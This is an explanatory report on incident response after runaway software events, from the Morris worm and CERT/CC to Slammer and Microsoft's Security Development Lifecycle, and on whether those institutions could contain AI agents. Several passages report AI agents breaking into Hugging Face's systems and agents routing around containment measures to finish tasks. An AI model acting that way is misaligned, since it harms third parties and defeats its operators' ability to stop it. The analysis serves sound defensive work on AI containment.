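# Institutions built after runaway software events and their fit for AI incident response

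## What does it take to stop software that is running out of control?

In a runaway software event, software spreads or does damage before its author or operator can stop it. These events can be attacks or mistakes. The Morris worm of November 1988 led the US government to set up a permanent team for such emergencies. Later events led to security programmes inside software companies, working groups of rival firms, legal procedures for seizing servers, and rules for releasing updates gradually.

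All of these institutions predate AI agents, which are software that chooses its own actions. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so whether such institutions could contain a damaging agent is now a practical question. An agent need not want power, or anything in particular, to do damage. It may be pursuing a task in a way that harms people who have no part in it.

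### Worms, botnets and the names they depend on

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help. It differs from a virus, which, as IEEE's *Worm* explains, has to attach itself to another program or file to travel. A worm gets in through a flaw in software exposed to the network, or through a weak login. Each copy then makes more copies, so a worm that starts on one machine and doubles every hour will be on about a thousand machines after ten hours and about a million after twenty, provided it keeps finding machines it can enter.

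A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by one operator. IEEE's *Botnet* notes that an infected machine appears to work normally while it carries out the operator's commands, so its owner has little reason to look for an infection. The commands travel through a channel known as command and control. The channel's weakness is that every infected machine must have a way to find it.

A domain name is often the chokepoint, a place where a few parties can cut off something that a runaway program needs. Domain names are readable addresses, such as example.org, that computers look up to find the numerical address of a server. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* describes the more than a thousand registrars that sell these names to the public, and the registries, one for each ending such as .org. Each registry keeps the master record of names under its ending and sets the rules for registering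 them. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, coordinates the system but disclaims responsibility for what people do with their names, and it lists spam among the matters outside its role. Whoever can change the record for a name can send every machine that looks it up to a different server, or to none.

The other standard defence is the patch, a change to a program that removes a fault. According to IEEE's *Computer worms*, patching is the main preventive measure against worms because they consistently exploit flaws for which a patch already exists. "Consistently" is a little strong, since attackers also use flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. But worms can still exploit flaws that have a patch, because it protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it.

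### AI agents, and where the model runs

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without approval for each one. The model receives a task and a description of the tools, then produces a command. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples of what agents do with little or no human oversight. When one route is blocked, an agent can try another, whereas a simple worm repeats the methods its author wrote into it.

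The options for stopping a misbehaving agent depend heavily on who holds the model weights, the file of learned numbers that is the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners, and users send requests to those servers. The company can refuse a customer's requests or change the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer cannot make anyone adopt a corrected version. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer could not recall the stolen copy either.

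Even a hosted agent usually involves several companies. One runs the model, another has built a product around it, and a third may own the systems the agent logs into. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, sorts the available measures by who can take them. The model's provider can revoke access, isolate the servers that run the model, restrict what the agent can do, or go back to an earlier version. The business that deploys the agent can disable the application or its connections to other systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cloud platforms and open-source projects among those who share responsibility, and concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe to rely on.

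### Six steps, and a program that will not stop sending mail

Whatever the software, a successful response has to get through six steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Find the source.
3. Find a chokepoint.
4. Have the authority to use it.
5. Act, soon enough to matter.
6. Clean up, and learn from what happened.

The standard guides have no separate step for finding a chokepoint or for getting the authority to use it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, covers detection, response and recovery, with lessons fed back throughout. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat, and recovery. Leaving these steps out is reasonable for an incident inside one firm, which owns the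 machines and can unplug them. But runaway software spreads from one owner to the next, so responders can find a chokepoint and still lack the authority to use it.

Suppose that a small company sells a program that sends appointment reminders, and that ten thousand dental practices each run it on one office machine. One evening the company issues a faulty update that stops the program from recording that a reminder has gone out, so each machine sends another every second. The ten thousand machines are now sending 36 million messages an hour, with no attacker involved.

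No dentist is likely to notice, because each practice has only one computer working a little harder than usual after closing time. A large mail provider is much more likely to notice, because it receives messages from all of those computers. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect trouble before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. But mail providers deal with floods of unwanted messages every day, and somebody has to decide that this one is an emergency.

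Finding the source takes longer. The messages come from ten thousand unrelated addresses, which looks like a botnet. Blocking the senders by hand, at one a minute, would take about a week of nonstop work. Instead, the analyst telephones a few of the practices and learns that they all use the same reminder program, which updated itself that evening.

The best chokepoint is the company's settings server. Every five minutes the program looks up the company's domain name and fetches its settings from that server, including one that turns sending off. Changing that setting would stop all ten thousand machines from sending within five minutes. Each mail provider could also filter out the reminders, but only for its own customers. The registrar could suspend the domain name, but cutting something off helps only if the program cannot run without it, and here it might make things worse. If the program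 falls back on its last known settings whenever it cannot find the server, the machines will go on sending and will also be unable to receive the instruction to stop.

By now the analyst knows which setting to change but has no right to change it. The company has that right, but its only engineer is on a night flight. An outsider who guessed the password and changed the setting would help everyone, but would quite possibly be committing a crime. The registrar's contract is with the company, not with the dentists or the people receiving the mail. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and to consider authorising their internet and cloud providers to contain certain kinds of incident automatically. This is good advice for one organisation, but they note in the same guide that partners in different organisations are usually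 "peers without authority over each other".

The engineer lands six hours after the update went out, reads the messages and changes the setting. By then the machines have sent about 216 million reminders. Changing the setting took a minute, and nearly all of the damage built up while people looked for the source and then for someone authorized to act.

The faulty program is still on ten thousand machines. The company has to write a patch, and the practices have to install it. At ten minutes per practice, installation takes nearly 1,700 hours of work, compared with one minute for the switch. Mail providers must unblock the addresses they blocked during the night. The company also has to learn why it sent an untested update to every customer at once and why only one person could turn the program off. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing such lessons as soon as somebody identifies them, because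 recovery now often takes weeks or months and others may need the information sooner.

### Containment and clean-up

The switch achieved containment, which means stopping further spread or damage, whether or not the faulty software is still there. The patching was clean-up, which means removing the software and repairing the affected systems. The two are easy to confuse, and a response can do very well at one and badly at the other. For example, a botnet is contained once its machines can no longer reach their operator, even if every one of them stays infected for years.

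Containment may also be temporary by design. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long each measure should last, with examples ranging from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent solution. The danger is removing a measure too early. Gruetzemacher, who writes about AI systems that have escaped human control on a catastrophic scale, accepts that such a system may survive for a while in a contained state, but warns that lifting containment before anyone has dealt with the threat brings the original problem back. Likewise, if the company lets the reminder program start sending again because the dentists are complaining, every unpatched machine will resume the flood of messages. Containment also does harm, in this case by causing patients to miss appointments, and that harm creates pressure to end it.

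Revoking an AI agent's access to its model may stop it within seconds. Clean-up then means finding out which files the agent altered, which passwords it copied, and whether it left any other program running. If the cause lies in the model itself, the provider may have to retrain it, or the next agent built on that model could do the same thing.

Gruetzemacher also argues that containment should depend on the kind of event. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures prepared in advance and quick to reset, like the halts that stop trading in a falling stock market. For a system that works against its operators he recommends a planned escalation, because an adversary, unlike an accident, adapts to each measure. The agents of most concern here fit neither description well. An agent that is trying to finish a task may look for a way around whatever blocks it, even if it is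 hostile to no one. Gruetzemacher allows that cases can overlap, and for these agents overlap may well be normal. A switch that would reliably stop the reminder program might only redirect them.

### Improvised groups and standing teams

On the night of the reminders, the people who responded were those who were awake and could find someone else's telephone number. Such a group forms for one event and disbands afterwards. The alternative is a response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, which is a standing group that receives incident reports and coordinates the response.

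The case for standing teams comes largely from people who run them. The CERT Coordination Center, founded after the Morris worm, produced the tutorial *Creating and Managing Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2004). It compares a response team to a fire department, which puts out fires and teaches people to prevent them. The advantages it lists are a single point of contact, a stable staff with incident experience, a faster and more uniform response, and existing relations with other teams. It also reports that many organisations first think about how to handle an incident after an intruder has got in. That is late, because the tutorial considers a team mature only after it has existed for at least two years.

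These claims are sensible, but they rest on experience, not on a comparison of events handled with and without a standing team, and the center's mission includes helping others form such teams. TechTarget's *Computer Security Incident Response Team CSIRT* goes further and excludes informal groups from its definition, on the stated belief that effective response is impossible without a formal team. Whether that is true should depend on evidence, not on a definition. An improvised group has the advantage that it can consist of exactly the people who control the chokepoint in the event at hand, while a standing team may control no chokepoint at all. A standing team would have given the analyst a number to call and perhaps a colleague who knew the engineer, but it would have had no more right than the analyst to touch the company's server.

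Nelson and colleagues describe incident responders who are on staff, under contract, or available when needed, and note that many organisations combine these. Before an incident, an organisation may need agreements about who will call whom and who may switch off what more than it needs a large permanent staff.

The institutions built after 1988 mix these forms in different proportions, and their founders had worms, botnets and faulty updates in mind. Which of the six steps do these institutions do well, and which do AI agents make harder? The answers may differ from step to step, because the provider of a hosted model can shut it off, which a worm's author usually can't do with a worm, but an agent can change its methods in the time it takes to find the person allowed to shut it off.

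## Why did the Morris worm lead to a permanent response team, and what could that team do?

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government agencies. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written it. *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of incident response (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), describes the worm as an experiment that Morris expected to be harmless.

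The worm had several ways into a machine. A debugging feature in sendmail, a widely used mail program, let it send a message that the receiving machine would run as commands. It also took control of fingerd, a program that provides information about a machine's users, by sending more text than fingerd had room for, which overwrote part of the program's memory. It guessed passwords, and it looked for machines that accepted logins from one another without a password. A site that closed one of these routes could still be infected through the others.

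When two copies of the worm met on the same machine, one was supposed to quit. But *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that one copy in seven never checked for others, and that copies due to quit first spent a long time guessing passwords. Machines filled up with copies until some could do nothing else. People noticed the worm within hours, largely because of its author's mistake. It destroyed no files, so a version that copied itself more sparingly might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

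### The response, 2 to 11 November

Staff at Berkeley saw an unusual load on one of their machines at about ten that evening, Eastern time, and by midnight they knew that the worm was using sendmail. Around 2:30 a.m., Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center warned a mailing list of network specialists and gave a telephone number at Berkeley. An hour later Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, anonymously sent the same list three steps that would block the worm's main routes. One of those routes was through fingerd, and nobody at Berkeley worked that out for another four hours.

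This message did almost no good. Its instructions were written about ten and a half hours after the worm's release, but most of the people who needed them could not read them. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, reports that one relay machine held the message for 20 hours and that it took another six to reach the team.

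Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first fix, which turned off sendmail's debugging feature, shortly before six on Thursday morning. He also suggested renaming the compiler and the linker, which the worm used to build itself on each new machine. This worked however the worm got in. At about eight, another member of the Berkeley group worked out the fingerd attack and mailed the explanation to a colleague, who did not read it for more than twelve hours. MIT and Purdue each had to work out the attack again that evening, and a mail fault kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the campus. Bostic sent out patches for both holes the same evening, but they arrived corrupted, and Spafford records that many sites had to wait until Friday.

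The delay came partly from the worm, which overloaded machines and networks, and partly from people trying to protect themselves. Many sites shut off mail or unplugged from the network, and the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military and research networks for almost a day. Eichin and Rochlis call cutting off mail a serious mistake. Warnings and patches travelled over the same network as the worm, so a site that shut off mail could no longer receive them, and neither could the sites it normally relayed mail to. The worm could still get in by routes that did not use mail. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections.

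Still, disconnecting a machine contains a worm well enough if the fix can arrive some other way and someone on site can judge it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory cut its links but stayed in touch with Berkeley by telephone, and it installed the fixes before reconnecting. Los Alamos National Laboratory fared much worse. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) records that the Los Alamos staff included no specialist in Unix, the operating system that the worm attacked. They received conflicting advice, did not get the first patch until Thursday evening, and could not tell who had written it or whether it was reliable.

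Even the experts had trouble trusting one another. When the MIT group telephoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the attacker. They offered a number at MIT that he could check in a public directory, but *With Microscope and Tweezers* notes that he never called back. The two groups exchanged code anyway. By then Spafford had set up a mailing list called phage, which reached most of the people working on the problem. By Friday evening the worm was gone from most sites.

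The following week's arguments were about whether to share the worm's code. By Saturday the MIT group had reconstructed the code in readable form. Like most other groups, it decided to describe how the worm worked but keep the code private, because anyone could add a destructive line or two and release it again. On 9 November a member of Purdue's staff put a cruder version online. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, pressed Purdue to remove it, and calls reached the university's president before somebody deleted the file. *With Microscope and Tweezers* is scathing about this response, because any infected site could have produced the same file with little effort.

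Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected, and no organisation had the job of counting them. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from a guess that the worm had reached 10% of the computers at MIT. Reporters then applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the Internet. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, also cites a Harvard researcher who asked users and estimated between 1,000 and 3,000 infections.

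### What the reviews asked for

On 8 November more than 75 researchers and officials met near Baltimore to review the attack. They unanimously agreed on eleven recommendations, most of which addressed specific failures from the previous week. People had not known whom to tell, so the attendees asked for a coordination center reachable at any hour, with staff on pagers at night if necessary. Fixes had travelled over the network under attack, so they asked for a bank of telephone lines that could broadcast status reports and patches. Sites had received patches from strangers, so they asked for a way to authenticate patches, along with legal protection for anyone whose good-faith fix caused harm.

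It also asked for a response team of specialists whom the government could mobilise quickly, and for good relations with what the participants called the "old boy network" of computer scientists. The second request was an admission that the government had not stopped the worm. The National Computer Security Center states that this informal network had stopped it, and that the network's future help would depend on its trust in the government.

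Eichin and Rochlis, who were at the meeting, thought the recommendations were hard to object to but unlikely to be effective. They also noted that no software vendors had come. This was a serious absence, because for most commercial systems only the vendor had the source code needed to write a proper patch.

A Defense Department team met on 14 November and came to similar conclusions. Its *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) credits a few talented people and the nature of this particular worm with averting a major catastrophe. It calls for a national center staffed around the clock, with contacts in industry and universities, an emergency means of communication, and access to senior decision makers if necessary. Neither review asked for the center to have the power to order a site to disconnect or a vendor to issue a patch.

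By then work on a prototype had already begun. Two officials at DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that sponsored the Internet, had spent 72 hours answering calls and coordinating the work at Berkeley and MIT. One of them, Bill Scherlis, then proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*. On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research happened to meet the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to put the team there.

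DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December, arguing that there were too many kinds of computer and network for any single organisation to keep all the necessary expertise in house (DARPA, 1988). The experts would stay where they were, and a coordination center, later known as CERT/CC, would connect them with one another and with the people who needed help. The team would serve the Internet's research users, and DARPA expected other communities to copy it. The first call came that night from a federal laboratory on the West Coast that had an intruder in its computers, and the case took ten days.

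### A hotline without authority

By the end of the center's first week, Richard Pethia, the manager the institute put in charge, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had no background in computer security. Slayton and Clarke describe an engineer whose job was to answer the phone, write down the problem and pass it to someone who understood it. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw that she could do this too, joined the team, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

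By mid-1989 the center had five people and a list of more than 100 specialists who had agreed to be on call for problems in their fields. DeHart (1989) announced the service to Internet users and described its mission as supplementing the informal ways experts already dealt with emergencies. The center also issued advisories, public notices that describe a flaw or an attack and tell administrators what to do about it.

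A university institute suited this work. It had ties to the military, industry and researchers, and it was neither a police force nor a competitor of the vendors, so victims and companies had less reason to fear sharing information with it. The Purdue episode had just shown how academics reacted to calls from an intelligence agency. The drawback of using an institute was that CERT/CC could only make recommendations. According to GAO, the center had no authority, and its officials knew they would have to earn enough credibility for people to act on their advice.

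Of the six steps, CERT/CC was designed to help with noticing an incident, finding its source and learning from it. At the chokepoint, it could only find the right person and explain the problem. That was still useful, because much of the delay in November 1988 arose when people who had the answer and people who needed it couldn't reach each other.

GAO thought the Internet needed more than this. No agency was responsible for the network as a whole, and each site looked after its own security, often through a researcher who managed the computers part-time. Almost a month after the worm, some sites had still not reconnected. GAO recommended creating a group, drawn from the federal agencies that funded the research networks, to set security policy for the whole Internet and make sure the new response teams did not duplicate one another's work. But its report also quotes the argument for leaving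 things as they were, that decentralisation had given the Internet the flexibility to grow.

A voluntary system also depends on victims being willing to report. Spafford's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (CERIAS, 2023) lists the value of sharing information among the lessons of 1988 that people have still not fully learned. Some organisations refuse to disclose break-ins, and government agencies often classify what they know or otherwise restrict access to it.

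### The WANK worm and the spread of response teams

DARPA had expected other communities to build their own teams, and several US agencies did so quickly. But separate teams could repeat the failures of separate sites. In October 1989, the WANK worm (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) infected computers around the world on DECnet, a different kind of network from the Internet. Analysts at several sites took it apart independently and, because of small errors in their work, didn't realize they were all looking at the same worm. Responders later concluded that they could have acted faster with a way to share findings with people they trusted.

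In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed an association for this purpose, which was named the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. Nine of the eleven founders were US government agencies. For a new team to join, an existing member had to nominate it and two thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The team also had to describe whom it served, how to reach it, and how it would communicate securely. Slayton and Clarke see these rules as a first attempt to replace personal trust with something that could work among strangers. The attempt only partly succeeded, since much of the trust still came from regional meetings and the dinners afterwards.

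CERT/CC also helped start response teams abroad, partly because intruders abroad were attacking American networks. When two people in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers, NASA contacted CERT/CC and the computing center that ran the Danish academic network. The center found the two people with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police. The network set up its own response team in the summer of 1991. Australia's team began after intruders used computers at three universities to attack government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing research money if they could not stop such attacks. Japan and Korea set up teams modelled on CERT/CC in 1996.

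FIRST had 59 members in September 1996, 42 of them American. By 2007 it had 188 members in 41 countries (Houle, *FIRST*, 2007). *Transforming cyber incident response*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives a later figure of 442 members in 90 countries. These numbers show that many organisations found a response team worth having, but they do not measure how much damage the teams prevented.

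Many countries now have a national team inside a government agency. Britain merged its national CERT into the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security created US-CERT in 2003 with CERT/CC as its partner, and the work later passed to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency founded in 2018. CERT/CC stayed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has since added a response team for AI security. CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies about their own systems, but it can only warn and advise most private companies, much as CERT/CC did in 1988.

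### Who should know about a flaw, and when?

One of CERT/CC's original goals was to help vendors repair flaws, and this became a larger part of its work as other teams took over more of the day-to-day incidents. In the usual method, now called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to a coordinator, who works out which vendors' products contain it and tells them. The vendors prepare patches, and everyone publishes at about the same time. A coordinator is most useful when many products share the flaw, because the finder may not know whom to contact.

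The case for keeping a flaw secret until there is a patch was already clear in 1988. That October, Berkeley sent out a patch for a hole in a file transfer program, but other vendors whose systems had the same hole did not. Over the next two months, intruders used the hole to enter several sites, including Lawrence Livermore, which had patched its Berkeley machines but was still waiting for another vendor's patch. The Mitre Corporation had installed the patch on many of its computers, but the intruders found one without it. GAO describes the result as a race, because publishing a fix also tells attackers where the hole is.

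The case against secrecy was that vendors were slow to fix flaws. More than a month after the Morris worm, several had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two holes it had used, and a vendor that left a repair for its next regular release might take six to nine months. One large vendor told GAO that a single fix could require about twelve different patches for its various machines and versions, that each had to be checked so that it did not open a new hole, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. It also did not always know who its customers were. These difficulties were real, but they also gave a vendor a strong reason to put off the expense while nobody outside knew about the flaw.

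During the 1990s critics complained that CERT/CC generally held back an advisory until the vendors were ready. Administrators could go for months without hearing about a hole that attackers were already using, and the advisory, when it came, might contain too little detail for them to test their own machines. The full-disclosure movement instead published flaws in detail, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Its supporters argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, and that only embarrassment made vendors hurry. CERT/CC's defenders replied that many more people could use a published attack than could discover one, and that most users could not protect themselves without a patch.

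In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise: it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair was unusually hard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, later set a limit of 90 days. Choosing a deadline takes judgment, because a short one exposes users whose vendor is still working on a patch in good faith, and a long one leaves users exposed to anyone who has found the flaw independently.

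The deadline gave CERT/CC a new way to press companies for patches. It still could not order a company to write one, but it could say in advance when the company's customers would learn of the flaw. This pressure works on a company that has a reputation to protect and still maintains the product, but it is far too slow for a worm that is already spreading.

### Who pays for it?

GAO reported in 1989 that CERT expected to rely on DARPA's money until the Internet community recognised its value and other funding appeared, probably within three to five years. CERT did find other sponsors, but it still depends heavily on the federal government. Teams elsewhere have also had trouble finding funding. Australian universities started their team with very little money after the government turned down their funding application in late 1992.

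The weakness of this arrangement became public in April 2025. Since 1999, the CVE list has given each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that advisories, patches and scanning tools can all identify it the same way. Response teams and security companies worldwide use these numbers. But MITRE, a non-profit, runs the list under a contract that CISA funds. On 15 April, MITRE warned the list's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for eleven months at the last moment.

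The CVE list never stopped operating, so the scare did little direct damage, but a service that the whole industry relied on had come within a day of losing its funding, and the extension lasted only until March 2026. Some members of the CVE board announced a non-profit foundation so that the list would not depend on a single government. Sharing the cost would make a sudden loss of funding less likely, but money from companies raises another concern. In 1997 a task force on the future of FIRST warned that commercial response teams might find it hard to cooperate, because they compete with one another and owe their customers confidentiality. Slayton and Clarke found that this concern faded as people moved between universities, government and private firms and kept their contacts.

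CISA entered 2026 with about a third fewer staff than a year earlier. The loss is greater than the headcount alone shows, because the agency relies mostly on persuasion and some of those who left were the people a company's engineers knew and would have called.

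## What did Code Red, Slammer and Blaster change at Microsoft?

A response team could warn people about a flaw, but the vendor had to write the patch and somebody had to install it on each machine. Between 2001 and 2003, the Code Red, Slammer and Blaster worms exploited flaws in Microsoft software that the company had already released patches for.

| Worm | Patch | Main outbreak | Days between | Machines infected | Doubling time at first |
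|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 | 359,000 in under 14 hours | 37 minutes |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | at least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | more than 100,000 in the first week | about 9 minutes |

### Why the patches did not help

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server program. An early version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. The version of 19 July chose addresses at random and infected more than 2,000 machines a minute at its peak. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted the victims in *Code-Red* by monitoring a large block of unused Internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so a machine that does so is probably picking addresses at random.

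Many of the victims apparently did not know that they were running a web server. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, but people usually leave a web server on overnight if they know they have one. Microsoft (2001) had warned in its bulletin that Windows 2000 Server was vulnerable as installed, because setup included IIS by default, but owners who had never heard of IIS were unlikely to read the bulletin. The networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft, however, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

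Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at the end of 19 July and start again on 1 August, and the media covered its expected return heavily. Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the infected machines every day to see which had been patched. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned.

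Slammer spread too fast for a late reaction to help. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer study by the same group, explains that Code Red had to open a connection to each new machine and wait for an answer, while Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which it sent to random addresses as fast as the infected machine's connection allowed, without waiting for a reply. It reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The worm had no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, and this led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and a disrupted emergency call center near Seattle, among other effects.

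Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that administrators had had six months to fix. Ahmad (2002) forwarded Microsoft's warning, *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, to the Bugtraq mailing list in July 2002. Microsoft (2002) notes that a later patch, released that October, also protected against the worm.

Blaster took less work to write than Code Red or Slammer, because its author copied the code of a working attack that a researcher had published ten days after Microsoft announced the flaw. CERT/CC's defenders had feared this outcome in the argument over full disclosure. A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released another worm, Welchia, which broke into machines through the same flaw and tried to patch them. Nobody had tested Welchia, and it caused significant damage of its own.

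Nobody knows how many machines Blaster infected. Researchers who monitored unused internet addresses saw at most 106,000 in a day, but Microsoft reported that its removal tool helped clean eight million computers in January 2004.

Some administrators had good reasons to wait before installing a patch. RCPmag's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) describes a June 2001 Microsoft update that made mail servers fail, and counts 100 security bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002. The bulletins averaged more than one a week and followed no fixed schedule. A careful administrator would want to test each patch before installing it on a machine the business depended on.

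### Filtering one port

Network operators could also limit the damage by blocking Slammer's packets. A packet carries a port number, which identifies the program it is for on the receiving computer. Slammer's packets all went to port 1434, and within an hour many networks had set their routers or firewalls to discard anything addressed to that port.

Filtering the port relieved the congestion but did almost nothing to stop the spread, because Slammer had infected nearly every vulnerable machine before the earliest filters went in. The filters did little harm, since hardly any important Internet traffic used that port. Moore and colleagues call this the ideal case. If Slammer had used port 80, which carries web traffic, or port 53, which carries domain name lookups, blocking the port might have done more harm than the worm.

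During Code Red, some providers temporarily blocked port 80 in both directions, which blocked ordinary web traffic along with the worm. Port filtering is therefore a good way to contain a runaway program only when the program uses a port that few others need, and a worm's author can choose a busy one.

Slammer was also easy to notice because it never stopped sending. If it had stopped after ten minutes, Moore and colleagues estimate that people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. They concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

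### The memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002, six months after Code Red and a year before Slammer, Microsoft's chairman Bill Gates sent all full-time staff a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". In it, he told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. His reasons were commercial. Microsoft was betting on new online services, and he warned that people would not use them unless they trusted the software.

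Many outsiders were unimpressed by the memo. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) suggested that it might be a public relations exercise, and pointed out that Microsoft had made the change Gates cited as good practice, to the Outlook mail program, only after years of public embarrassment.

Microsoft then spent enough to counter some of that suspicion. It stopped 8,500 Windows engineers from writing new code, trained them in security, and had them search the existing code for flaws. eWeek's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* reports that the company planned for a month, that the work took nearly two, and that the halt accounted for most of a $100 million cost. It also notes that Microsoft's net income was more than $1.5 billion in a single quarter, so few other software companies could have paid as easily. A year after the memo, Gates wrote in *Gates Memo*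 that Microsoft had spent more than $200 million on Windows security in 2002.

The training included threat modeling, in which a team lists what an attacker might want from a program, every route outside data can take into it, and what could go wrong along each one. According to Gates, this exercise uncovered half of the bugs that engineers found during the halt.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

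Microsoft couldn't halt development every month, so it spread the same security work over the whole life of a product. Steve Lipner, one of the people responsible for this work, recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders approved the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) about two years after the first training. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes six stages of the SDL.

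In the requirements stage, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, who stays until release. In the design stage, the product team makes its threat models and records the attack surface, the parts of the program an attacker can reach. Features most customers do not need should be off by default. During implementation, programmers use safer ways of handling text and memory, automatic tools scan the code for known kinds of mistakes, and testers fuzz the program, feeding it malformed input to see whether it breaks.

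In the verification stage, when the product is complete enough for outside testers, the team reviews the code again, including code carried over from earlier versions. The central team conducts a Final Security Review two to six months before the software is finished. If the reviewers find many flaws, Lipner and Howard say the team should go back and find out why the earlier stages missed them, since repairing only the flaws they found would leave others in place. The last stage, support, begins after release. Staff investigate each reported flaw, issue a patch, and change the tools or the training so that programmers are less likely to repeat the mistake.

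The Code Red flaw shows how these stages might work together. An extension to the web server accepted more text than it had room for, the same kind of fault as in fingerd in 1988, and did so before checking who had sent the request. Threat modeling should have identified that code as dangerous, because any stranger on the Internet could reach it. Testers using fuzzing would probably have sent it an overlong request. Even if everyone had missed the flaw, leaving the extension off by default would have protected the many server owners who never used it.

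Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for software that handled personal data, connected to the Internet or went to organisations. Games for very young children were among the few exceptions. The central team's independence mattered as much as the list of stages, since a product team with a deadline has a reason to decide its own work is safe enough.

### Patch days, automatic updates and a firewall

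The SDL reduces the number of new flaws but does not protect machines whose software is already flawed. Three other changes dealt with installed software.

In October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft began to release most of its security patches on one day a month, the second Tuesday. Administrators could plan a day for testing and installing them, which made delay less tempting. But a finished patch may wait weeks for release while the flaw stays open, although Microsoft can still release an urgent patch on any day. Each patch day also restarts the race between attackers and administrators that GAO described in 1989.

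With automatic updating, owners no longer had to install patches themselves. Windows could already download its own patches in 2002, but people had to turn the feature on. Microsoft urged them to do so when they installed Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large free update released in August 2004. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) quotes a Microsoft manager as saying that the vast majority of Service Pack 2 users had turned it on. Automatic updating can also deliver a faulty update to millions of machines at once, which is the problem that staged rollout addresses.

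Service Pack 2 also turned on the Windows XP firewall by default. The firewall discards incoming connections that no program on the computer has requested, so a worm's first packet never reaches the vulnerable program, even if the owner hasn't patched it. This would have mattered a great deal in August 2003, when Blaster attacked a service that was on by default in every version of Windows (Microsoft, 2003). Windows XP already included a firewall at the time, but it protected only people who had turned it on.

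### How good is the evidence?

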